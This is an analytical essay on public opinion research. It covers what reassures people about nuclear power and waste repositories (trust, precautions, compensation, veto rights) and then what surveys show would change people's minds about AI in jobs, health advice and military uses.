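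Finns have become much more supportive of nuclear power over the decades of planning. When regular polling began in 1983, one in four viewed it positively and nearly 40% negatively, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Energy Public Support Remains at All-Time High in Finland*. By April 2026 the figures were 66% and 8%, as Finnish Energy's *Nuclear power remains popular in Finland* (2026) shows.

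At first sight, Finland seems to confirm the 2008 forecast. In that survey, 51% of Finnish opponents said a permanent solution for waste would win them over. In February 2008, 19% of Finns viewed nuclear power negatively, so losing half of them would leave about 9%, and 8% view it negatively today.

But the fall in negative views doesn't match the timing of progress on the repository. Nurmela's *Opinions on nuclear power* (2025) shows that negative views rose to 25% in spring 2015 and were still at 25% in spring 2016, just after Posiva got its construction licence. They fell to 16% by 2021 and 6% by April 2023, more than three years before STUK approved the repository. Finnish Energy's *Popularity of nuclear power continues strong in Finland* (2024) lists three causes of rising support: the start of a new reactor project in 2004, the climate debate in the 2019 elections, and the 2022 energy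 crisis. The energy industry has good reason to credit the repository if it can, but the list includes no step towards building it.

Since 1995 Energiateollisuus has also asked Finns whether nuclear waste can be safely buried in Finnish bedrock, a direct measure of whether they believe this solution would work.

| Autumn | Want more nuclear power | Agree that waste can be safely buried | Recent events |
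|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 31% | 27% | |
| 2001 | 33% | 31% | Parliament approves the repository in principle |
| 2009 | 44% | 32% | |
| 2014 | 36% | 27% | |
| 2016 | 30% | 31% | Construction licence, November 2015 |
| 2021 | 50% | 39% | |
| 2022 | 65% | 50% | Russia invades Ukraine |
| 2025 | 54% | 46% | |

The share of Finns who believed nuclear waste could be safely buried barely changed for almost 20 years, while parliament approved the repository and Posiva dug the tunnels. In 2009, 48% of Finns disagreed that waste could be safely buried, but 69% wanted to keep or expand nuclear power, so at least 17% held both views.

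The biggest change was the 11-point rise in belief between 2021 and 2022. Finland's need for electricity had changed, and many Finns seem to have decided first that they wanted more reactors and then that the waste would be manageable. Posiva had applied for its operating licence and STUK had started checking the application, but neither event gave the public new evidence that the rock would contain the waste.

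The repository may still have helped. Belief in safe burial rose from 27% to 39% between 2014 and 2021, while construction was under way and before the energy crisis. People may have responded to years of visible progress, an effect we would miss by looking for a jump at each official decision. However, support for more nuclear power fell slightly between 2014 and 2016 even as belief in safe burial edged up, which is some evidence against the idea that this belief drives support.

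A comparison with the United States suggests that any effect of Finland's nearly finished repository was small. The share of Finns who wanted more nuclear power rose 12 points, from 42% in 2020 to 54% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that they favoured more plants rose 16 points, from 43% to 59%, although the United States had no repository. The comparison is rough, because the Finnish question had a middle option for people who were content with the current amount of nuclear power and Finland was much more exposed to the war. If anything, that exposure should have raised Finnish support faster, which makes it less likely that the repository had much effect.

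The change in opinion has also been uneven. Demokraatti's *Kysely* (2026) reports on a survey by Eva, a business-backed Finnish think tank, published a week after Onkalo got its licence. Six in ten Finns thought more nuclear power was the best way to produce more electricity, but only four in ten women did, compared with more than three-quarters of men. In the Energiateollisuus survey, men's support for more nuclear power was 39 points higher than women's in 2009 and 42 points higher in 2025. Women's support grew from 22% to 34% over that period, but the gap persisted through most of the work on the repository.

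People living near the site may have different worries from the rest of the country. *Community divided* (Kari, Kojo and Litmanen, 2010) reports a June 2008 survey of residents in and around Eurajoki. Compared with a 1994 survey, people seemed to want less information about safety and more about effects on the environment and health. One worry may have replaced another, though wanting information isn't the same as worrying. Only 20% of those contacted replied, so the 606 answers may not represent the area well.

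A randomised experiment could avoid some of these problems. In *Information and Support for Nuclear Power*, Remes (2025) registered a plan to give a random half of a sample of Finnish adults a short factual text about small modular reactors before asking whether they accept the reactors. The text covers the rules for such reactors and the unresolved question of their waste, so any effect would show how people respond to a frank description, including the problems, and couldn't be attributed to reassurance about waste.

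### What belief does to the forecast

The Finnish figures can still be used to correct the 62% forecast. The Eurobarometer question asked opponents to assume that the waste problem was solved, but only 46% of Finns believe that waste can be safely buried, even though Finland has a site, a design and more than 40 years of preparation. If the same share of the European opponents who said they would switch had believed that a real repository was safe, support in 2008 would have risen by about 8 points instead of 17.6, to 52%. With the Finnish share from 2008, which was 31%, the gain would have been between 5 and 6 points.

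Even these figures probably overstate how much solving the waste problem would increase support, because they are based on belief among the whole Finnish public, not just opponents. They also don't account for people who were content with nuclear power but would become worried on learning that its waste needs a repository designed to last 100,000 years.

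## When does an assurance reassure people, and when does it alarm them?

Few people can check whether a repository will contain radioactive waste for 100,000 years, so they have to judge an assurance that it will by who gives it. Many also have mistaken ideas about the waste. *Public Beliefs, Concerns and Preferences Regarding the Management of Used Nuclear Fuel* (Jenkins-Smith, 2011) reports a 2010 survey in which 40% of Americans agreed that spent nuclear fuel could accidentally explode like a nuclear bomb, which it can't, and only 38% disagreed. People who answered this and three similar questions correctly rated the risk of nuclear energy at 4.05 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.76 for those who got none right.

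### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

In 2000 the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, how much they knew about each, and how much they trusted the authorities in charge of it. For hazards people knew little about, those who trusted the authorities saw much less risk and more benefit, but trust made no detectable difference for hazards they knew well. Siegrist and Cvetkovich concluded that people rely on trust when they can't assess a risk themselves.

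The ratings show only correlations, so people may also come to trust the regulators of technologies they already like. But when Siegrist and Cvetkovich controlled for trust, the tendency to see risky things as useless also weakened, so what looks like a gut feeling about nuclear power may partly be an opinion about the people who run it.

Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is much easier to destroy than to build. In his study, 103 students rated how 45 imaginary news stories would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear plant, and the bad news had far more effect than the good. Accidents and lies make news, whereas safety mostly consists of nothing happening. As Kasperson (2011) told Congress, the only one of the many trust-building steps Slovic tested that had even a moderate effect was a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the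 legal power to shut the plant if they thought it unsafe.

It is partly reasonable for trust to fall faster than it rises. Suppose a woman thinks her local plant is equally likely to have careful managers, who cause a scandal about once in a hundred years, or careless ones, who cause one about every ten years. A year without a scandal raises the chance that they are careful from 50% to only 52%. A year with a scandal lowers it to 9%, and she would need about 24 quiet years to get back to 50%. An annual report of no incidents, even when true, is therefore weak evidence that the managers are careful. A board with the power to close the plant is more useful to her because she can rely on it without first deciding whether they are.

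*New Information and Social Trust* (2002), by Cvetkovich, Siegrist and two colleagues, tested the asymmetry in how people respond to good and bad news, using two surveys on the nuclear and food industries. People's reactions depended not only on whether the news was good or bad but also on how much they already trusted the industry, and that initial trust tended to persist after they received new information. The same assurance can therefore work when it comes from a regulator people already trust and fail when it comes from one they don't.

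### Nevada and the Department of Energy

In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain the only candidate for a national nuclear waste repository. Many Nevadans thought it had picked their state for political reasons.

Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people nationwide to learn whether people weigh a repository's costs and benefits or judge it mainly by how dangerous it seems. Nevadans' willingness to accept the repository depended on how serious they thought the risk was, especially to future generations. Their view of the risk depended partly on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the repository safely.

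The researchers also asked about annual rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000, and none significantly reduced opposition. The surveys could have missed a small effect, but the result makes sense if people were worried about their descendants, because a rebate paid to today's residents does nothing for someone born in 300 years. Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office, which commissioned the surveys, had an interest in the answer because the state was trying to disqualify the site, as *Nevada's predicament* explains.

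The Department of Energy had earned some of the distrust. Slovic, Flynn and Layman, in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, blame the mishandling of radioactive waste at the department's nuclear weapons plants for a distrust that nobody could quickly remove. In 1991 they thought a national repository was unlikely in the foreseeable future, and so far they have been right.

A national poll in March 2002 gives some idea of how people weigh scientific assurances against possible harms. More than half of the 1,000 respondents said they didn't know enough about the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain to take a side. Interviewers then read everyone three favourable and three unfavourable facts and asked whether each made them more likely to support or oppose the site. In *Partisanship, Information, and Public Opinion About Yucca Mountain*, Nowlin scored the answers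 from −2 to 2, with positive scores meaning more support. The statement that scientists expected the rock to isolate the waste for thousands of years averaged 0.52, and the statement that waste could contaminate groundwater averaged −1.15.

So the possibility of contamination counted more than twice as much as the scientists' view that the rock would prevent it. Other bad news had less effect. The site's distance from Las Vegas, 90 miles, scored −0.44, and the prospect of waste passing through the respondent's own state scored −0.48. Scores also varied by party. Nowlin estimates that strong Republicans gave the six facts an average score of 0.22 and strong Democrats −0.38. All these scores are people's own guesses about what influenced them, and such guesses can be wrong, as they were for the students who misjudged the effect of the messy crib.

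### Precautions against an unproven danger

Even people who trust the source of an assurance may wonder why it was necessary. The most thorough research on this signalling effect concerns radiation from mobile phones and phone masts, for which scientists have not established any health risk.

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested two opposite predictions. Precautions might raise trust in the authorities and so reduce worry, or people might take them as a sign that the danger was real. In October 2003 the researchers gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria a short text about "electrosmog", a popular name for electromagnetic fields. In every version, an international commission stated that existing limits protected the public adequately. One version stopped there, and three others each added a precaution:

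- The commission nevertheless recommended keeping exposure from mobile phones as low as possible.
- Many local communities wanted to keep masts away from places such as schools and hospitals.
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend a long time.

Participants then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog, from 1 to 7. All three groups that read about a precaution felt more threatened on average than the group that didn't, although the difference for the recommendation to minimise exposure could more easily be due to chance. Wiedemann and Schütz's statistics imply that which text people read explained about 5% of the variation in their answers, so the effect was small.

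Half the participants also read that some scientists doubted whether the current limits were sufficient. This had no detectable effect on how threatened they felt, which is odd if precautions alarm people by hinting at scientific doubt. A second experiment, with 84 people, added a sentence saying that local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts go. People who read it had less trust that the authorities were protecting public health, but they did not feel significantly more threatened.

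None of these texts told readers that they had gained protection. Austrians who learned that Switzerland's limits were ten times stricter had a fair reason to wonder whether their own were strict enough. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people react to precautions that others recommend, demand or have than of how they react to a fix that already protects them.

The 1999 request to remove thimerosal from vaccines was similar to the first of these texts. The phone experiments make it plausible that the request alarmed some parents, though they can't show how many.

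### Does the alarm replicate?

*The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006) replicated the original study with 639 people at two Swiss universities. Precautions again tended to increase concern and did not increase trust. *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) found a weaker effect among 3,902 students in nine countries. Precautions raised worry in some countries and for some kinds of text but not others, and they did not calm people either.

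*A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) combined the experiments on precautions. On average, reading about precautions made mobile phones seem riskier by 0.16 standard deviations and phone masts by 0.17. For masts, this means that a randomly chosen person who had read about a precaution would be more worried than a randomly chosen person who hadn't around 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

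Later studies cast more doubt on whether precautionary messages alarm people. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) tried to make such messages less alarming in an experiment with 1,717 Australians, but found that the ordinary messages had not raised worry. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* describes an experiment in which 137 people had a fake exposure to a Wi-Fi signal. Those who had read precautionary advice reported no more symptoms than those who hadn't.

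The largest recent test is Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, in which 2,169 people in Germany and Greece read one of three texts. The first gave basic information, the second added tips on reducing their exposure, and the third also explained the difference between precaution and prevention. The tips did not make people more worried or less trusting, and they made people feel more able to protect themselves. They made phone use seem riskier only for someone who takes no precautions, which is roughly what the tips implied. But people who read the third text saw more risk than those who read the first.

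The results may be mixed partly because the studies tested different kinds of precaution. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues note that alarm has often appeared in studies of brief messages or of official measures such as stricter limits, while advice on what people can do for themselves has produced weaker or no alarm. Using a headset gives people some control over the risk, which helps lower dread. Stricter limits may instead make people wonder what the authorities know. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of precaution in a single large experiment. The early studies may also have overstated the alarm, since the newer ones are bigger and better designed.

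Evidence on nuclear power is mixed. *Nuclear waste* (1987) reports a study of 805 people in south-west England, who answered questions before and after a television documentary about the safety of the Sellafield nuclear reprocessing plant. Their attitudes became significantly more anti-nuclear. But the documentary may not have been meant to reassure viewers, and it may have raised problems as well as answering them. In contrast, the Oregon students who read about federal monitoring of nuclear plants rated nuclear power as less risky.

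Those students already thought nuclear power was risky, so the assurance addressed a fear they had. People who had given phone masts little thought had less fear to relieve, and the text may have given them a new worry. This difference could explain why similar information had opposite effects, although the studies differed in many other ways.

### Money as a warning or an insult

Compensation is another way to respond to people's concerns. A waste site might lower the value of someone's house, and a payment could make up for that. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested compensation in Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate for a nuclear waste repository.

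Interviewers first asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository, and 50.8% said yes. The interviewers then repeated the question but added that parliament had decided to pay everyone in the host community, and support fell to 24.6%. The payments ranged from roughly $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year, and the size made no significant difference. When the interviewers raised the offer for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind. In a second survey of 206 people, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4% after the offer, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

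Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that payment displaced civic duty, an effect economists call motivation crowding-out. Someone has to take the country's waste, and a resident who agrees to it without payment can feel she is doing her part. Once she is offered money, agreeing looks like selling her safety.

Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, give the idea a mathematical form. In their model, an extra euro of compensation raises or lowers a person's support depending on the sign of

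**pₛ + mₛᵣ**

The first term, pₛ, is always positive. It is how much her support improves the project's chances, and so her chance of getting the money. The second term, mₛᵣ, is how much the extra euro changes the moral satisfaction she gets from supporting the project. If the money reduces that satisfaction, the second term is negative, and her support falls whenever it outweighs the first.

Suppose a resident puts the harm from a waste site at $500 a year and her sense of having done her duty at $600. She accepts the site without payment. If a payment of $300 reduces the value of duty to $100, the two together are worth only $400, so she refuses. A payment of $500 would be enough for her to accept, so a small payment can be worse than a large one or none. This doesn't fit Wolfenschiessen very well, because larger offers did no better there.

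Residents could also have taken the offer as a sign that the site was dangerous, but few told Frey and Oberholzer-Gee that they had. A bigger weakness is that the economists asked the same people twice, without a comparison group that was asked again with no money offered. The survey also didn't predict the village's vote. Wolfenschiessen supported the project in 1995, although the canton of Nidwalden as a whole narrowly rejected it.

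### A larger test with power lines

Simora and colleagues avoided the problem of asking people twice. They asked 6,568 German household heads how they would vote in a hypothetical referendum on new overhead power lines in their neighbourhood. Germany needs such lines to carry wind power from the north. One group heard nothing about compensation, a second heard that their community would receive money for nature conservation, and a third heard that each household would receive its own payment. The researchers assigned the groups and amounts at random.

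| Yearly payment per household | Would vote yes, money to the community | Would vote yes, money to the household |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| €250 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| €500 | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| All amounts | 65.5% | 62.6% |

Without any offer, 66.8% would have voted yes. The community payments had no detectable effect. The household payments reduced support by 4.2 points overall, though the fall for the €500 offer could easily be due to chance. The drop in Wolfenschiessen was far larger, at 26 points. When Simora and colleagues leave out city dwellers, who are the least likely to get a new power line nearby, there is no clear evidence that payments lowered or raised support.

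About 37% of the people who voted no after an offer agreed that they had taken the compensation as a bad sign, but the figure doesn't measure how many voted no because of it. In the household group, 37.4% voted no, so the no voters who saw a bad sign made up about 14% of the whole group. The payment lowered support by only 4 points. Unless it also won over many other people, most of them would have voted no without it. People offered community payments were almost as likely to see a bad sign, and their votes hardly changed. The researchers also supplied the list of reasons, which makes it easy to agree with one that played no part in the decision.

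Compensation sometimes raises acceptance. Simora and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which community payments had a small positive effect in most EU countries, but not in Germany. Overall, money seems to change acceptance less than economists would expect, and it can backfire among people who would have agreed without it.

### Outside oversight and the right to refuse

Kunreuther and colleagues thought strict federal standards and local control over the repository might build enough trust in Nevada. Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues later asked Americans about arrangements like these in research for the Department of Energy. They surveyed 2,017 adults online in June 2012 for *Public Preferences Related to Consent-Based Siting of Radioactive Waste Management Facilities* (2013).

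Majorities wanted state governors and citizens voting in a referendum to be able to veto a site, but not federal agencies or campaign groups. They thought communities should be free to withdraw until the developer applied for a licence, but most opposed withdrawal after regulators had granted one. So people value being able to reverse a decision, but not indefinitely.

The survey also shows whose assurances people might believe. People trusted the National Academy of Sciences and the national laboratories most for information about risk. They thought industry groups, the Department of Energy, the nuclear regulator and the national laboratories tended to play down risks, and that environmental groups and the Environmental Protection Agency tended to exaggerate them. They considered only the Academy unbiased.

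Support for a nuclear waste repository rose when the plan included a nuclear safety research laboratory on the same site or would allow a plant for reprocessing spent fuel. Large payments to the state and community raised support less. The laboratory may appeal to people because it brings skilled jobs, or because scientists working next to the waste can notice when something goes wrong. Only the second reason makes the laboratory an assurance.

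The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, a deep repository for waste from nuclear weapons production that opened in 1999, is a real example of a project with outside oversight. A technical group independent of the Department of Energy had been reviewing it for the state since 1978, and opposition among New Mexicans gave way to support over the 1990s. Nobody can separate the reviewers' effect on opinion from the effect of the jobs or of people getting used to the project.

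Jenkins-Smith and colleagues analysed 269 attempts to site nuclear facilities in 31 countries over 50 years. Involving the public had no statistically detectable effect on whether the facility opened. But planners tended to involve the public when there was already opposition, so participation could look useless even if it helped a little. More democratic countries were also less likely to complete a facility, as we would expect if giving people a say lets them refuse.

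A fair procedure may also matter less than what people think of the technology. Reedy, Anderson and Nowlin (2023), in *Technical issues and engagement processes*, used a national American survey to compare citizen panels and expert panels as ways of choosing a nuclear waste site. People who had served on a jury or liked citizen panels were more willing to let one decide. But people's views of nuclear power seemed to matter more than their views on procedure in whether they would support a panel's decision to put a site in a community. These are correlations from a hypothetical case, but they suggest that approval by 20 neighbours won't persuade someone who opposes nuclear power to accept a waste site.

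### When an assurance is likely to work

Whether an assurance does more good than harm depends heavily on how many people are already worried. Suppose an announcement calms one in five of the people who are worried and alarms one in twenty of those who aren't. In a town of 1,000 where 500 are worried, it calms 100 people and alarms 25. Where only 100 are worried, it calms 20 and alarms 45. At these invented rates, the announcement alarms more people than it calms if fewer than 200 were already worried. Assurances should therefore work better for nuclear accidents, which most people have heard of and many fear, than for an obscure preservative. A company facing a little-known problem would often do better to fix it and explain the fix to anyone who asks, provided it isn't hiding anything people have a right to know.

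Who gives an assurance matters most when people can't check the claim. An assurance is more likely to reassure people if it comes from someone with nothing to gain, such as an academy of scientists, or if it gives residents a power that doesn't depend on trusting the operator. The best-supported example is a board that can shut down a plant, although the evidence comes from students reacting to imaginary news. A voluntary promise from a company that people already distrust has neither advantage.

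Precautions are less likely to alarm people if they are routine or if people can take them themselves. People don't take a seat belt as a sign that a particular car is dangerous, because every car has one. By the same reasoning, a rule that covers a whole industry should alarm people less than special measures at one site, though I know of no experiment that compares the two.

Money works best when it covers a loss that people have named, and seems riskiest when it goes directly to individuals whose support rests on a sense of duty. A right to refuse reassures people only if it is real, so whoever grants it has to accept that people may use it. Nidwalden's voters rejected the repository in 1995 and a revised plan in 2002.

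## What do people who reject AI say would change their minds?

When pollsters asked European opponents of nuclear power to imagine a safe solution for its waste, 39% said they would change sides. Researchers have since asked similar questions about AI, usually by having people imagine AI that does a job better than a person can. The answers give some idea of how much opposition depends on what AI can do today. But as in the nuclear poll, people are predicting how they would react to something they haven't experienced.

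### 940 jobs, rated twice

The largest of these studies, Simon Friis and James Riley's *Performance or Principle* (2025), surveyed 2,357 American adults, with quotas to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person read standard descriptions of 10 jobs, drawn at random from a list of 940, and said whether AI should assist the workers with their core tasks or take over those tasks completely. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises the study in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

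Friis and Riley asked people about AI as it was, then asked them to imagine AI that outperforms people at a job's core tasks and costs much less. Full automation had majority support for 30.0% of the jobs with existing AI and 58.3% with the better, cheaper AI. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article republished by the Shanghai university SUFE, reports that support for AI that only assists workers was already 94% and rose to nearly 96%.

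Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is. Counting the jobs makes this look too strong.

| Result | Jobs out of 940 |
|---|---|
| Majority supports automation by existing AI | 282 |
| Majority supports automation only by better and cheaper AI | 266 |
| No majority even then, but no clear moral objection | about 279 |
| Morally off-limits | about 113 |

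The 58% includes 282 jobs that a majority of people were already willing to automate. Of the other 658, 266 (40%) gained majority support with better and cheaper AI. The 40% could understate how much resistance faded, because support may also have risen for some of the remaining jobs without reaching a majority. It could also overstate the change, because a job counts even if support only rose from 49% to 51%.

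### Jobs people want to keep human

To find the jobs people consider off-limits to AI, Friis and Riley measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI for a job is wrong in itself, however well it performs. People rated their agreement with seven statements about each job, such as "this job should remain off-limits to machines", and the average gave each job a score from 1 to 7. In *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges (5.62) and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored lowest, at 2.17.

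Friis and Riley classified a job as repugnant only if the whole margin of error around its average was above 4, the middle of the scale. They classified it as permissible if the whole margin was below 4, and as ambivalent if the margin included 4. About 12% of jobs were classified as repugnant.

That percentage depends partly on the size of the survey, which produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per job (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026, *Morally Repugnant AI?*). Suppose people's scores for a job typically vary by 1.8 points around the average. With 25 raters, the margin of error is about 0.7 either way, so a job needs an average above 4.7 to count as repugnant. With 250 raters, an average just above 4.2 would be enough, and more jobs would count as repugnant. Some "ambivalent" jobs may therefore be ones that most people object to slightly.

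About 279 jobs fall between the off-limits ones and those people would hand over, and they are harder to interpret. SUFE's examples of jobs for which better technology wasn't enough include nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers. A bad reactor operator can cause a disaster, so people may not have trusted the promise that AI would do better. Some bakery customers may like to know that a person made their bread. A safety record could reassure people worried about reactors but is irrelevant to those customers.

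The repugnance scale resembles the "no matter what" question about GMO food, and many people who said yes to that question later accepted exceptions. But unlike the GMO question, the scale lets us check whether people were agreeing with any sweeping statement. Those people would have given every job a high score, but the average scores for jobs range from 2.17 to 5.91. Support for automating the off-limits jobs also didn't rise when Friis and Riley described better AI. This is some evidence that people meant their objections, at least when they were offered only better performance.

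### What the imagined AI leaves out

Friis and Riley asked the same people both questions, so some respondents may have guessed which answer the better AI was supposed to change. The Swiss survey on payments for a nuclear waste site also asked the same people both of its questions.

The survey also states that the better AI exists, so respondents don't have to decide whether to believe a company that claims to have built it. Suppose 40 out of 100 people would let existing AI do a job and 60 would let the better AI do it. If only half of the 20 who changed their minds believed the company's claim, support would be 50, which is not a majority. Many of the 266 jobs could miss a majority in this way.

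AI that does a job better and more cheaply than people would presumably eliminate more jobs, so it could also worsen the common worry about job losses. Support rose anyway, perhaps because people were considering one job at a time, and usually someone else's. A person can be content for AI to replace file clerks and transport planners without wanting it to replace workers in 548 occupations at once. In the article that SUFE republished, Riley warned that people might be less comfortable "when it actually starts happening".

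Workers' views of their own jobs suggest the same thing. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed American workers about which of their tasks they would like AI to take over. The most common reason for wanting this, chosen in 69% of responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. People who give that reason expect to keep their jobs, but in Friis and Riley's scenario they might not.

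Asking about a whole occupation may also be too broad. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to AI, and found that many would use it for some parts of their job but not others. One academic used it to find the key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Another participant would use it to extend an existing promotional image but not to create a whole show poster. A survey that asked these people whether AI should do their job would have missed most of what they accept.

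AI has improved a great deal since *Performance or Principle* appeared in October 2025, so recent polls offer a crude test of whether opposition fades as performance improves. In Gallup's polls, Americans were more likely to say in 2026 than in 2025 that AI does more harm than good. That question covers far more than automating jobs, and some people may now be worried because AI is so capable, but improvement hasn't made people more favourable to AI overall.

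### Asking people to name their own condition

Friis and Riley asked people to react to a fix the researchers had chosen. In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) let people name their own. The researchers recruited 197 Americans of varied age and ethnicity and gave each of them five possible uses of AI. A group of 100 considered AI that replaces workers, and the other 97 considered AI that gives health advice. For each use, people said whether it should be developed and why, completed a sentence about what would reverse their decision, and said whether they would use it.

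Mun and colleagues scored a yes as 1 and a no as −1, so the percentage who said yes can be calculated from the average. For example, the AI primary school teacher averaged −0.24, which means 38% said yes.

| Use of AI | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
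| Primary school teacher | 38% | 43% |
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 85% |
| Healthy food swaps | 90% | 79% |
| Summaries of health research | 89% | 80% |
| Lifestyle coach | 81% | 70% |
| Medical advice before seeing a doctor | 67% | 62% |

People most often named functionality, or how well the system works, including its accuracy, bias and privacy. It came up in 53% of answers. Limits on how people use the system came up in 40%, and effects on society, such as job losses, in 36%. Only 7% said that nothing would change their minds. An answer could mention more than one condition, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

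Most of the 53% comes from people who already approve, so it is less encouraging than it looks for a company planning a technical fix. About seven in ten of the 985 answers came from people who wanted the AI developed and were explaining what would turn them against it, such as a medical adviser often getting the diagnosis wrong. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that effects on society were the most common concern among people who rejected a use. Good performance therefore seems to matter more for keeping supporters than for winning over opponents.

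The exact percentages are uncertain. In the published paper, functionality came up in 43% of answers about replacing workers and 53% of answers about health, which should average about 48%, not 53%. The two versions of the paper also used different AI models to categorize the same answers. The share mentioning effects on society was 42% in the first version and 36% in the second, and the AI categorization agreed least with human readers on this category.

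The 7% probably understates how many people would never change their minds, because asking people to complete a sentence that says the AI should be developed "if..." prompts them to think of a condition. The tasks that required German opponents of GMO crops to come up with exceptions worked in much the same way.

### Why someone says no

Mun and colleagues also sorted people's explanations into cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs results, and rule-based reasoning, which treats an act as right or wrong in itself. Cost-benefit reasoning appeared in 91% of the answers about the IT specialist and 93% of those about the nutrition planner, the two uses people disagreed about least. Rule-based reasoning was most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%). People who gave a rule-based reason were about 23 percentage points less likely to want a use developed, after adjusting for the other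 kinds of reasons they gave.

Whether an answer is rule-based doesn't reliably show whether a technical fix could address the objection. One participant wrote, "Humans need human interactions in order to learn properly." That sounds like a principle, but it is also a claim that a trial in schools could support or undermine. Another opposed the AI telemarketer because it threatened their own job. That objection is entirely about consequences, but a better AI telemarketer would make it stronger.

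In the labour-replacement group, 41% of answers were rejections. Improving AI's performance alone may not persuade people in this group, because they often object to what AI would do if it worked well. Restrictions on its use look more promising for some of them. One participant would accept AI in government benefits offices if it only read and screened applications and left the decisions to people. Officials could meet that condition with existing technology.

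### Risk is only part of the objection

If opposition to AI were mostly about danger and usefulness, those two qualities should predict which uses people accept. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 589 Americans and 100 uses of AI, from thanking a chatbot to letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Each participant considered 12 uses. For each one, they ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

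The researchers predicted each use's average acceptability rating from the pattern in the other 99. The five qualities together explained 91.4% of the variation between uses, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. A use can therefore seem safe and useful but still be unpopular because people find it deceptive or unnatural, or because it leaves nobody to blame.

For uses by organisations, their model gives a rough estimate of how much acceptability would rise if nobody saw a use as risky. The nuclear launch decision had the lowest score, 1.31, and 94% of its raters called it risky. In the model, lowering that share to zero raises acceptability by 0.94 × 1.64, or about 1.5 points, to 2.85. If everyone also came to see the use as beneficial, the score would rise by about another point, to roughly 3.8, which is still slightly unacceptable on average. The calculation stretches the model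 well beyond its data, since no real use resembles a risk-free nuclear launch, but it shows how much of the objection comes from the other qualities.

These figures are weak evidence of what share of opponents a fix could persuade. They explain why people accept some uses more than others, but a company wants to know why one person accepts a use that another rejects. Only about 37% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between uses. The 91.4% may also be too high, because people ticked the qualities just before they rated acceptability, and anyone who already disliked a use could have ticked the unpleasant ones. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the views of people who accepted each use with those of people who rejected it. The qualities then explained 46.6%.

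People who accepted a use of AI and people who rejected it largely agreed on which uses were riskier than others (a correlation of 0.69), but hardly agreed on which were more beneficial (0.20). An argument about benefits may therefore persuade few people who aren't already sympathetic.

Some of the other qualities have fixes too. A company could reduce dishonesty by telling customers when they are talking to AI, and a law could make a named person liable for an automated decision. It is harder to think of a fix for unnaturalness. Who uses the AI can also matter. In Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024), 578 people judged tasks such as diagnosing cancer. They considered AI less morally acceptable than a human doing the same work, but more acceptable in a high-status organisation than in a low-status one.

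### Weapons that choose their own targets

Military AI should be a hard case for technical fixes, because many campaigners argue that machines must never decide who dies, however accurate they are. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. People rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units with no human involved.

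The autonomous defence system ranked last in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). For uses involving lethal force, people most preferred AI that gives advice, followed by AI that acts under human supervision, and then AI that acts alone.

Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition by asking whether people agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Principled opposition made almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together. It did lower support for the autonomous defence system, but even there, seeing AI as good for society was about four times as strong a predictor, in the opposite direction. Some people who agree that autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable seem to accept one that defends their country.

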